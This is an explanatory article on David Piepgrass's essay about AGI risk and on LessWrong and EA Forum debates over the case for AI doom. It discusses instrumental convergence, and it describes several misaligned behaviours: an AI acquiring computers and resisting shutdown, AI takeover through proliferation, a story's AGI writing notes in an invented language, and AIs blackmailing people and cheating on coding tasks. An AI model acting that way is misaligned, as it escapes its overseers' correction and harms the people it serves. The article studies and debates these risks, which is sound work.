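# David Piepgrass on explaining AI existential risk to general audiences

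## Who is David Piepgrass, and what has he written about AI risk?

David Piepgrass is a Canadian software developer who writes about the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. He posts as DPiepgrass on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites where AI risk is a regular topic. His main article on the subject, "GPT5 won't be what kills us all", is written for general readers. He published it elsewhere and reposted it on the EA Forum the following year.

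Piepgrass does not work in AI research. In a job notice on the EA Forum, he described his employer as a small, fully remote company whose software manages water for the oil and gas industry. He estimated that he had written about three quarters of the product himself. It came to about 125,000 lines of code, where he thought most developers would have needed 500,000, and he plainly considered the smaller size the achievement. He also listed "vibe coding" (getting a language model to write software from plain instructions) among the skills a candidate might bring, because he did not know how to do it.

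Piepgrass's own early projects include MilliKeys, a keyboard for the PalmPilot, a handheld organiser of the late 1990s. He also wrote a Super Nintendo emulator and a GPS navigation system that took traffic into account. He later started Loyc, a set of open-source projects, because he wanted to improve programming languages and developers' tools. He says he has long lacked interest in making money and has an "unhealthy interest" in foundational software, which markets neglect because nearly all of its benefit goes to people other than the maker. He knows of no funding for such work outside universities.

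So Piepgrass earns to give, meaning he keeps an ordinary job and donates part of his pay. The phrase comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Piepgrass says he came late to the movement, and some of its organisations have turned him down, which has made him suspect that they undervalue their own community. In the job notice he called himself "a writer with no audience" and left readers to judge whether this was because his writing was dull.

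One of his philosophical comments, about which animals deserve moral concern, gives a fair idea of how he argues. Piepgrass starts from the premise that consciousness is a real feature of the world, as quarks are, whereas "car" is only a convenient label for a heap of parts. His second premise is that only beings with experiences matter morally. Third, he assumes that we are fairly typical of the beings that have experiences. If the world contained vastly more experience than humans have, it would be surprising to find oneself human, so the total is probably not vastly larger than the human share. The third step is the weak one, since philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as a random draw. Piepgrass partly concedes this, calling the reasoning fallacious but reasonable as a default, and morally hazardous for anyone who takes it as certain.

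### The forums and their voting

LessWrong grew out of essays on clear thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. He became the best-known advocate of the AI doom argument, that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. LessWrong's regulars call themselves rationalists. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement and covers global health, animal welfare and many other topics besides AI. Many people use both sites, and Piepgrass describes himself as "a rationalist EA". He is outside the AI profession but has much in common with the people who discuss AI on these forums.

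Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. LessWrong scores agreement with comments separately, so a reader can reward a comment for being well argued while disagreeing with its conclusion. Scores can be small. In November 2023, the LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) posted *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, a linkpost (a forum post that introduces and links to an article on another site) for an article published in the magazine Palladium nine days earlier. The linkpost had 22 karma and 11 comments, whose scores ranged from minus 1 to 11.

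A few karma points can affect who sees a LessWrong post. One podcast feed of LessWrong posts is called "LessWrong (30+ Karma)", a threshold that the Palladium linkpost would have missed. The feed includes a talk by TurnTrout (2025), *A Simple Explanation of AGI Risk*, written for educated laypeople, much the same audience as Piepgrass's article. TurnTrout gave the talk at a reunion of Grinnell College, an American liberal arts college. TurnTrout has a doctorate in AI alignment and works on it at Google DeepMind, while Piepgrass has no such credentials to attract readers.

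He also dislikes the voting system. He wrote on the EA Forum that critical feedback can help a person grow even when it hurts, but that a downvote conveys only hostility. He added that the recipient can't tell whether it came from a fellow community member or a visitor from SneerClub, an online group that exists to mock rationalists. He thinks written discussion is hard enough already, and that forum software should not make it easier for people to upset one another. His complaint has some merit, since a writer can't tell from a score of minus 3 whether readers found the reasoning bad, the tone rude or the subject tiresome. The separate agreement vote partly addresses this, but only for comments.

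### AGI, alignment and instrumental convergence

Discussions of AI risk rely on a few terms that regulars on these sites seldom explain. *AGI doesn't need understanding, intention, or consciousness in order to kill us*, an essay that circulated on LessWrong, gives the plainest definition of AGI, which is a technology that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Narrow systems, by contrast, are built for a particular job. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, another LessWrong post, uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do both astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), even though evolution never selected anyone for skill at either. Its first reason for alarm is that an AI with this ability in science and engineering would probably overtake people immediately or very soon after.

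Such a system could exist before it is affordable to run. *james oofou's shortform*, a running page of short posts on LessWrong, forecasts a "proto-AGI" in 2027 that can do much but not all human intellectual work, followed in 2029 by true AGI that is very expensive to run at full capacity. In this forecast, human-level AI becomes cheap only with the next model, in 2030. The world then starts to change fast, with a boom in robot-building a year later. The dates are guesswork. The cost of running an AI also matters to Piepgrass's argument. His article places most of the danger in what he calls a low compute-to-intelligence ratio, the possibility that a given level of intelligence needs little computing power.

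Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. One key point of *The Problem*, a plain-language account of the standard case for worrying about AI, is that building artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with the wrong goals "would be lethally dangerous". A commenter on james oofou's page reduced the case to three assumptions: nobody can beat a superintelligence; being intelligent does not make a mind share human values; and human survival depends on particular, complicated values that nobody knows how to specify. The commenter added that even a specification that looks right to the people who wrote it may have unexpected results once a machine interprets it.

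Another commenter thought this was full of gaps, writing that there was no evidence that "human values" form a coherent whole and no reason to think every AI would need them. That objection weakens the idea that safety requires a complete written account of what people care about. It does less to weaken the narrower worry that a powerful system might pursue something its makers never intended. In response to the claim that superintelligence would mean handing over control of the world, the commenter also asked whether people would give the AI control or the AI would take it.

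The usual reason for expecting an AI to take power is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, a machine whose only aim is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. It therefore has reason to acquire computers and resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it a desire for power or a fear of death. The same reasoning applies to almost any other long-running aim. Much of the dispute about AI doom is over whether real systems will pursue their goals so single-mindedly.

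Newcomers can easily miss this step because specialists tend to assume it in their writing. One example is *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. A reader on james oofou's page complained that the list simply assumes an AI will turn murderous. A defender called that false, but acknowledged that the list has no section justifying instrumental convergence, only a link and a note that it skips some background. Yudkowsky explains in the preamble that he had tried several times to write a well-organised version, failed, and settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was to publish nothing.

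### The article and how it reached the forums

Piepgrass wrote "GPT5 won't be what kills us all" to explain his mental model of AGI risk to a general audience. He did not claim that the ideas were original. When he reposted the article, he said he had aimed to make the explanation "engaging, accessible and logical". He argues, roughly, that the first AGI is unlikely to be the most dangerous one, because the trouble comes from the many others that will follow it. The article had almost no readers when it was first published, and he kept making small changes to it afterwards.

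Piepgrass returned to the article after arguing on Substack, a newsletter platform, with David Shapiro, a commentator whom he calls an accelerationist, meaning someone who wants AI development to go faster. By Piepgrass's account, Shapiro mostly ignored him and then deleted the entire conversation. "A bit miffed", Piepgrass decided to try a friendlier audience. He shared the article on the EA Forum as a linkpost with a short synopsis and asked readers whether he had done a good job.

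The linkpost says that Piepgrass wrote the article "last year". The title treats GPT-5 as a future model, which suggests he wrote it between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and people began to speculate about its successor, and August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The EA Forum post would then date from 2024 at the earliest. The exact date matters little to the argument, since Piepgrass was not forecasting one company's product but using "GPT-5" to mean the next model that nervous readers had in mind at the time.

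Besides the article and its synopsis, his writing on AI consists of forum comments. One of them, on LessWrong, appears in the same discussion on james oofou's page. A newcomer there had found the existing essays scattered and exploratory, and asked for a single article that presents the AI doom argument from start to finish and tries to be logically sound. Readers recommended five pieces, including Yudkowsky's list, a commentary on that list that one reader found easier to follow, and an introduction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Someone else said that the philosopher David Chalmers had asked for the same thing a year earlier and that no such article existed.

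The sceptic about "human values" brought up Piepgrass. This commenter had seen cogent overviews of AI safety and articles predicting doom, but no cogent article that predicted doom, and concluded that there are no good reasons to predict extreme doom. The commenter added that DPiepgrass had said "something similar" and been downvoted for it. Piepgrass did share the complaint about the literature, telling EA Forum readers that he knew of nothing by Yudkowsky that was both clear and complete. But he almost certainly did not share the conclusion, because he wrote a long article to persuade strangers that AGI could kill them.

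### What he thinks could happen

Piepgrass's stated view is broader than that article's title, which suggests he expects the worst. In an EA Forum comment about how AI will change the world, he wrote that he had thought about the matter a fair bit and saw "an extremely broad range of outcomes", from human extinction through various dystopias to utopia. He then added "utopia" again, this time in quotation marks, presumably to mean a future that someone advertises as ideal but others would not choose.

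He put no probabilities on any of these, unlike many people in the debate. *The Problem* quotes two different figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The number he would give to governments was a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but in April 2024 he actually put "the existential threat" at more than 50 per cent. On james oofou's page, a commenter who had spent most of two years' working time on the arguments for and against doom arrived at roughly 50 per cent, with wide uncertainty. The same commenter thought you could reach that number much more roughly, by observing that humans sometimes do amazing things and sometimes amazingly stupid ones. Figures like these make Piepgrass's refusal to pick a number seem less evasive than it might otherwise.

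In his comment, Piepgrass also wrote that many effects of AI are probably fairly predictable, especially in the near term, and that people working on other causes need to know about them. But someone who runs a global health programme can't be expected to forecast how the whole world will change. He wanted detailed, quantitative models of the broad changes first, perhaps from superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), so that specialists could then work out what those changes meant for their own fields.

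## How does his article argue that AGI is dangerous?

In his synopsis on the EA Forum, Piepgrass summarizes the article in three steps. He argues that the main danger is that the compute-to-intelligence ratio may be low. The first AGI probably won't be the most worrying one. But it will lead to others, and competing developers will then produce more numerous and varied designs.

The article takes a while to reach its argument that AGI is dangerous. One forum reader remarked that it is long and opens with a discussion of consciousness. Piepgrass replied that he had brought up human consciousness only as an analogy, and hoped nobody had read it as a claim about machines. The three steps of his argument don't require machines to be conscious, because a program that breaks into a power station does the same damage whether or not it has experiences.

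They do need several premises about hardware, business and control that Piepgrass doesn't state in the synopsis.

### How much computing power does AGI need?

The ratio determines how much computing power a machine needs to match, say, a good engineer. If it needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, only a few companies and governments will own an AGI, and inspectors can find every one. If a gaming PC is enough, almost anybody can have one and nobody can count them.

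Piepgrass says only that the ratio might be low. Suppose the chance of a low ratio is one in four. Then most of the total risk comes from that case only if catastrophe is more than three times as likely with a low ratio as with a high one. That is plausible if the danger grows with the number of people who can build or copy an AGI, but much less plausible if one AGI in a guarded data centre is already deadly, because a high ratio would then give no protection.

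The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is the best evidence that a low ratio is possible. *Foom & Doom 1*, a LessWrong post about a sudden leap in AI, cites the brain as proof that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be discovered. The post adds that most researchers who work on language models underestimate what a system built on that core could do. The brain shows that efficient general intelligence can exist, but not when engineers will be able to build it or whether they can do so with existing chips.

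The trend is easier to establish. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a hypothetical system needed 10,000 chips today, and the computing power required for its level of ability fell at that rate, it would need about 1,667 chips after one year, 278 after two, 46 after three, and one or two after five. With a threefold yearly gain, it would still need about 370 after three years. The calculation also assumes that a trend measured on today's models would continue for AGI, and nobody knows whether it would.

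Those 10,000 chips could be the hardware for training the system or for running it. Training happens once and produces the finished model, while every copy of the model needs computing power for as long as it runs. Developers currently use far more computing power to train a model than to run it, and *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts the same for AGI. If the invented system took 10,000 chips six weeks to train, then three years later a small company could train it in the same time with 46. But someone who stole the finished model would need only enough hardware to run it, which might be a few chips even on the first day.

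Low running costs therefore increase the number of copies of existing AGIs, while low training costs let newcomers build their own. Piepgrass's phrase covers both. His third step, about varied designs, depends mainly on low training costs, or at least on people being able to alter a stolen model substantially without starting from scratch.

### Why the first AGI would lead to others

The first AGI is likely to be expensive, limited and closely watched. One LessWrong commenter, who assumed gradual progress, expected it to have little influence for similar reasons. The commenter imagined a giant research project whose AGI costs $10 billion to deploy. An owner paying that much would notice what the AGI was doing.

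Others would follow for ordinary reasons. *Is the cat out of the bag*, another LessWrong post, observes that computing power gets steadily cheaper and that AI techniques tend to be simple once somebody has found them. Practically anyone might be able to build powerful AI soon after the first group does. Stealing from the leader could speed up the followers, but they wouldn't need to do it. This part of Piepgrass's argument seems solid, provided that neither a government nor the leader stops the followers.

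Much of this has a precedent in *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), Asya Bergal's essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It describes a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal was extrapolating from machine learning at the time, when large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She thought people concerned about AI had paid more attention to races among a few big players. She also raised a second possibility, closer to Piepgrass's, in which safe AGI comes first but can't protect the world from the unsafe AGIs that arrive soon afterwards.

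*Brainstorming*, an unfinished story on LessWrong, shows how such a sequence might go. A company called Axim builds the first AGI, Andy, and deliberately gives it no long-term memory or ability to make long-term plans. Other AGIs watch Andy for banned activities, including AGI research. Six months after Axim's discovery, an employee at a smaller rival, BitWise, finds a different and more efficient design. He demonstrates it on a model with only five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), far fewer than leading systems have.

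The two companies then gradually relax their precautions. Each improves its AGI's memory to keep up with the other. In the third year BitWise puts its AGI on phones, and Axim does the same a month later, although its executives think this is unsafe. Hackers extract the BitWise model within weeks. The chipmaking countries sign a treaty to stop building new AI chip factories, but by then hundreds of millions of AGIs are running on phones people already own. The most alarming new design comes from a 20-year-old with eight employees. He uses pirated AGIs to develop a model with no limits on its memory or goals. Four of his first nine models fail tests of ethics or empathy, and one of them keeps notes in a dense language it invented.

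This story makes it easier to see what the argument depends on, though it isn't evidence. The argument requires that Axim sell its AGI widely instead of using it to shut out rivals, that the precautions be features a competitor can remove, and that the hardware be too common to be recalled under any treaty.

### Why variety might matter

The last step assumes that more designs mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each new AGI design independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of a hundred designs causes a catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Under these assumptions, the first AGI is a minor part of the problem, even though later designs are no more dangerous.

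That sum relies heavily on the risks being independent. If a hundred companies all run copies of the same model, they share a single risk, which stays near 1 per cent. In *Brainstorming*, most of the companies that announce their own AGI are using technology leaked from the two leaders. Competition can also make products more alike, because copying a success is cheaper than inventing an alternative. Piepgrass's argument depends on developers continuing to try new designs even when they could copy a good one. Some surely would, if only to avoid the restrictions on the existing design.

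A commenter on LessWrong went further and predicted that the population of AGIs would be far more uniform than the human population, because the most powerful AGI could copy itself until it occupied most of the world's computing power. If that is right, the outcome depends on which design does this first, and the variety of AGIs that Piepgrass describes never has time to develop. The commenter argued that people therefore shouldn't count on good AGIs to restrain bad ones, since AGIs that share a design would probably go wrong for the same reason.

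The sum also depends on one bad design being enough to cause a catastrophe. A low ratio doesn't guarantee that, because cheap intelligence helps defenders too. If a rogue AGI runs on 46 chips and the authorities have 10,000, they can run more than 200 AGIs of the same quality against it. To get from "anyone can have an AGI" to "someone will cause a catastrophe", Piepgrass needs a premise that his three steps don't include, either that attack is easier than defence or that some kinds of damage can't be undone. That premise is reasonable, and an engineered disease is the obvious example, since one laboratory might be enough to release it and containing it might take years.

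### Could the first AGI be decisive?

The strongest objection to his second step is that, if a low ratio is possible, as his first step claims, the first AGI could be the one to worry about. A laboratory might suddenly discover an efficient design when it already owns hardware bought for an inefficient one. A company with 10,000 chips that finds a design needing 46 could run about 217 copies at once, or put the spare hardware into a single much more capable system. No rival would have had time to prepare. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts something like this, with a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI emerging suddenly "into an utterly unprepared world".

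*AGI Ruin* contains the classic version of the objection. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable system with even a moderate connection to the outside world would have little difficulty acquiring overwhelming power that no longer depended on human infrastructure. In his usual example, the AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences as a first step toward nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules. If he is right, a second or third AGI hardly matters, because the first sufficiently capable one would leave humans unable to build another.

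Piepgrass "doubts" that the first AGI is the most worrying, but he doesn't rule it out. His sequence makes most sense if AI improves gradually, so that the first AGI is inefficient and only roughly as clever as people, and the cheap and powerful ones come later. In that case, he disagrees with Yudkowsky much less, because Yudkowsky's claim is about a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers", which could be a later AGI.

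How quickly the first AGI could become that powerful depends partly on how much intelligence extra hardware adds. The foreword to *Brainstorming* suggests that intelligence normally grows with the logarithm of computing power. Under that rule, each tenfold increase in hardware adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, so extending a lead takes ever larger amounts of hardware. Later in the story, the 20-year-old's tests fit a square root better, and he thinks his AGIs will probably end up more powerful than he is. If intelligence followed a square root, a hundredfold increase in hardware would multiply it by ten. Intelligence has no units that would make either formula exact, but logarithmic growth favours Piepgrass's second step, while anything much steeper favours the objection.

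Gradual progress doesn't remove the objection either. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that a leader could still gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. A company might hoard its discoveries for a few years, or even months, which could be enough when progress is very fast. It could also lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. But a company that refuses to sell its innovations gives up revenue and may fall behind rivals that do sell, and spies, hackers and departing staff carry knowledge away. Piepgrass's emphasis on competition in effect assumes that these leaks and commercial pressures will outweigh the leader's advantages.

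The leader might also deliberately prevent anyone else from building AGI, which AI safety writers call a pivotal act. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a post about how many AGIs could run on the hardware that trained the first one, thought this was the main case in which that initial number matters. Otherwise, the commenter expected containment to last only a few months before AGIs occupied most of the world's computing power. For Piepgrass, those months separate an AGI that someone controls from many that nobody controls. Neither his synopsis nor his replies discuss what the first developer might do in that time.

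His second step seems reasonable if efficiency improves gradually and the leading company behaves like a normal business. But it isn't a safe assumption about AGI in general, and one of the better reasons to doubt it is the possibility of a low ratio, which he considers the main source of danger.

### How it differs from the standard case

Piepgrass starts from how many AGIs there will be and how little they might cost. The standard case starts from the goals and actions of one very capable system. *The Problem* argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will pursue goals, and that developers are likely to give it the wrong ones. The number of companies that have built such a system is secondary to that argument. Yudkowsky also expects weaker and weaker groups to become able to build AGI, but he treats that mainly as a deadline for making the first powerful system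 safe, while Piepgrass treats it as the danger itself.

Piepgrass borrows from the standard case. A forum reader asked whether the article answered Yudkowsky's list or *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which set out much of the theory. Piepgrass replied that he hadn't read Bostrom but expected the book to contain "the standard stuff", such as instrumental convergence and outer and inner alignment. (Outer alignment means giving an AI the right goal, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to adopt it.) He had left out Yudkowsky's ideas because he found the list unconvincing. He wrote that, for easy reading, he leaned into instrumental convergence without naming it. He also presented the danger as machines resembling people "too much" rather than setting out the alignment problem.

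That last choice changes the argument. People already know that ambitious humans compete, lie and grab resources, so the danger of a machine that resembles them needs little explaining. But the natural response is to build machines that don't resemble them. Instrumental convergence is supposed to block that response, because it predicts the same behaviour from a system with no human drives. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an imagined superintelligence with no malice towards anyone. It cares about perhaps millions of "strange things", and living, free humans are not the best way to get any of them.

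The two pictures may be compatible. *Brainstorming* predicts that developers will aim for something humanlike without knowing how to achieve it, and will end up with minds that are partly alien. Such an AGI could want power, as humans do, but lack the affections that restrain most people. Still, anyone who relies on the human comparison has to explain why an AGI would inherit human ambition without a human conscience.

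Piepgrass's synopsis and replies omit two other parts of the standard case. The first is rapid self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and becomes much more capable in a short time. His argument doesn't need this, because competition among human developers also makes AI more capable, though more slowly. The second is how hard it may be to correct a powerful system that resists correction. His argument does need some version of this, because otherwise people could repair or switch off each bad design as it appeared. A low ratio partly fills the gap, because if thousands of strangers have copies on their own computers, the developer can't recall them all, even if no copy resists.

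### What happened to the GPT-5 forecast

OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors. GPT-5 didn't kill us all, so the title was right.

The prediction was safe, because if it had been wrong, no one would have survived to say so. Many people who disagree with Piepgrass about everything else would have made it too, including those who think AGI is impossible. The reaction to the model was mostly disappointment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI news, collected some of the arguments in September 2025 in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, thought the truth was more mundane and that OpenAI had over-hyped the model and handled the launch badly.

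Another commentator, Prinz, pointed out that much of this depended on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. The company could have given the name to o3, an earlier reasoning model, or saved it for the unreleased model that had won gold at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Prinz estimated that the first choice would have put "GPT-5" four months earlier and the second four months later, with quite different abilities each time. OpenAI's choice of name is therefore weak evidence for either Krishnan's conclusion or Piepgrass's title.

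The claim behind the title is that the danger will come from later and more numerous systems. GPT-5 is harmless, as that claim predicts, but it would also be harmless if there were no danger at all. A real test would be whether small groups can soon reproduce what the leading developers build, and whether they make new designs or just copies.

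## How did readers respond?

The short discussion on the EA Forum didn't settle whether Piepgrass had done a good job. The reader who commented on the post's length and opening also asked whether it contained any response to "the classic case for AI Risk", such as Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's. That reader seems to have been deciding whether to read the article at all, and may have taken Piepgrass for a sceptic, since a title about what won't kill us can easily sound reassuring.

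Piepgrass guessed that Bostrom's book covers instrumental convergence, outer alignment and inner alignment. It does cover the first, but researchers coined the other two terms in 2019, five years after the book came out. Piepgrass called Yudkowsky's list "annoyingly incomplete and unconvincing" and asked the reader to point him to anything better.

Other people had already called Yudkowsky's list incomplete. In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called it excellent but wished that Yudkowsky had organised it more logically and shown which claims depend on which. Mowshowitz would have kept the rants, because they show what Yudkowsky thinks of the situation.

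Yudkowsky partly explains this in the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that people have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and each wants to see a different "obviously key" point addressed first. Some become "loudly upset" when he starts elsewhere. Whether readers find the list incomplete may depend on which objection they brought to it. Piepgrass didn't say what he thought was missing, so nobody could have supplied it.

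### The search for a single article

In September 2024, james oofou, a newcomer, asked LessWrong for a single article on AI doom. The recommendations soon led to an argument about Yudkowsky's list. titotal, a regular critic of AI doom arguments, denied that it was a "one stop shop" and wrote that anyone who didn't already agree with Yudkowsky on 90 per cent of the relevant issues would find it "completely unconvincing".

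Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, answered "Of course" and asked, "What kind of miracle are you expecting?" He also complained that Yudkowsky doesn't go into much depth on the main counterarguments or give enough detail to get close to "logically sound". He would have liked something more condensed, but still found the list valuable as the closest thing to a one-post summary of why Yudkowsky is pessimistic.

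The two men agreed that the list wasn't what james oofou had asked for, but disagreed about how much anyone could reasonably expect from an article. Gillen has a point about committed opponents. Someone who rejects nine premises out of ten needs nine arguments, each with answers to the usual objections, and that would fill a book. But most newcomers have never thought about the premises, and a much shorter piece might be enough for them, provided it didn't skip the steps that specialists find obvious.

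The other suggestions suited different readers. Seth Herd recommended Mowshowitz's commentary, which is most useful to someone who also wants to read the list. Richard Ngo's introduction can be read without the list. The suggestions didn't give james oofou an agreed answer, and a newcomer who followed them all would have had five pieces to read instead of one.

The list does help critics, because Yudkowsky numbered his claims. Within days of the thread, Noosphere89 (2024), in *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, went through them point by point, starting with the third item, Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" with a dangerously intelligent system. A claim like that is much easier to quote and dispute than an argument scattered over dozens of essays, or one that a writer has smoothed out for easy reading, as Piepgrass did.

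### No good article, so no good reasons?

A sceptical LessWrong user called TAG brought Piepgrass into the thread. TAG inferred from the lack of a cogent article that there were no good reasons to expect doom. TAG also mocked another explanation for the lack, that Yudkowsky is too intelligent to explain himself to "lesser mortals", who should believe him anyway. TAG added that Piepgrass had said "something similar" and had "of course" been downvoted.

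TAG didn't say what was similar, though it may have been Piepgrass's criticism of Yudkowsky's writing. The "of course" implies that LessWrong punishes this kind of criticism. But titotal and Gillen were listing the faults of Yudkowsky's best-known post in the same thread, so the subject was hardly taboo.

TAG's inference has some merit, but it doesn't support so firm a conclusion. The lack of a good article is evidence against doom only to the extent that good reasons would have produced one. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody would have set out good reasons well by now if they existed, and a 10 per cent chance that there would be a cogent-seeming article even if they didn't. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that good reasons exist, and then found no such article, should drop to about 31 per cent. That is a real change, but well short of the disbelief TAG advises. The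 result also depends on demanding a single article, when a sound case could be spread across several.

Another LessWrong commenter largely agreed with TAG, suggesting that the problem might be the lack of a good argument for "Certain Doom" rather than poor communication. The commenter added that nobody in the industry seemed to think their work would get them killed. Someone replied that plenty of people at the top laboratories put the chance of doom above 80 per cent. If so, the commenter was wrong about the industry. But outsiders can't check the reasoning behind those estimates, so the estimates don't replace the missing article.

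### What two votes can show

In August 2024, Piepgrass complained that people had downvoted one of his comments without explaining why. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the comment had a score of −1 after two votes. TAG wrote a few weeks later, possibly about the same comment.

The two votes might include only one downvote, because the forum software gives each new comment an automatic upvote from its author. If that upvote was worth one point and Habryka counted it, a single reader's two-point downvote would have brought the score to −1. If he didn't count it, two readers could have taken off a point each.

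Neither case is much evidence of what the wider readership thought. If readers were evenly divided about a comment, two voters picked at random would both downvote it a quarter of the time. If four readers in five liked it, both would still downvote it one time in 25, so a frequent commenter would eventually see it happen. Real voters also aren't a random sample, since people who feel strongly are more likely to vote. A score of −1 shows that at least one person wanted to see less of that kind of comment, but it doesn't show what LessWrong readers in general think of Piepgrass's views on AI.

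Piepgrass had few readers and wanted to know what he had done wrong, so written criticism would have helped him more than votes. Another LessWrong user noticed that likes on Twitter seemed related to the quality of the user's own work, while karma on LessWrong did not. The user suggested that this was because people vote on LessWrong to say "I want to see more of" something, or less, and not to give feedback. This is one person's impression, but it fits Piepgrass's experience.

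### Is there a standard argument to answer?

People with much more influence than Piepgrass later made the same complaint about the missing article. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics who say the work of their AI company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They wrote that they wanted to engage but there was "no standard argument to respond to", so they settled on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing to a canonical case.

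The book came from an effort to explain the danger to the public. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* had announced the plans of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and hinted at a website, a book and an online reference. Barnett and colleagues weren't satisfied with the book. In the chapter that explains why AIs would develop alien motives, they found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no empirical research. They also wrote that the book does not "cleanly lay out" its premises, a criticism similar to the one Piepgrass had made of the list.

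A reader called Tristan agreed that no single text represents the whole field, but didn't think this excused critics. He wrote that they can read several texts and answer the best form of the argument, as academics do all the time. He thought the claim about alien motives was a red herring, because people already want different things and a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. He and his friends had found flaws in the book and then repaired its argument with ideas from elsewhere, and he wished the book's critics had done the same.

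Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged reposting the essay on the EA Forum, objected that a repaired argument may no longer be the one its authors hold. Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on alien motives, and would probably reject Tristan's version. Bouchard conceded that refuting them wouldn't refute everyone who worries about AI. Both points seem right. A critic of the book should answer the argument made in it, but showing that AI is safe requires answering the other versions too.

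Piepgrass's article is one of those versions. Barnett and colleagues point out that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite in their book, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, is human rather than alien. This is a problem for the book but not for Piepgrass, who presents the danger as machines that are "too much" like people. Their objection that developers make technologies safer by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them is a more serious challenge to him. But if he is right about cheap AGI, many copies will be run by people who don't install the fixes.

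Their main charge, that the doom argument is unfalsifiable, also has a longer history. In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a commenter called Matthew, very probably Barnett, had argued that anyone so confident about the final outcome should be able to predict something about what happens before it. Others replied that the final outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the steps leading to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Matthew agreed that such cases exist, but answered that physics and chemistry give us strong reasons to expect those outcomes, and that he had seen no comparable reason to expect AGI to end in human extinction.

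Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has published detailed forecasts about AI, questioned the word "unfalsifiable". He argued that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to another theory that makes the same predictions, which makes the other theory equally unfalsifiable. If optimists and pessimists both expect friendly chatbots for the next five years, seeing them wouldn't be evidence for either side. Optimists must therefore have some other reason for their view, and they should say what it is.

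Barnett and colleagues do offer a reason, though they present it as a point about evidence. They write that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should think so without specific evidence. This is sound advice about coworkers because we know from long experience that they hardly ever poison people. We have no such experience with machines more capable than ourselves, so the comparison assumes much of what the two sides dispute.

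The charge applies less to Piepgrass than to Yudkowsky and Soares, because people can test his claims about cheap and numerous AGIs long before a catastrophe. But those tests couldn't show whether such AGIs would kill anyone.
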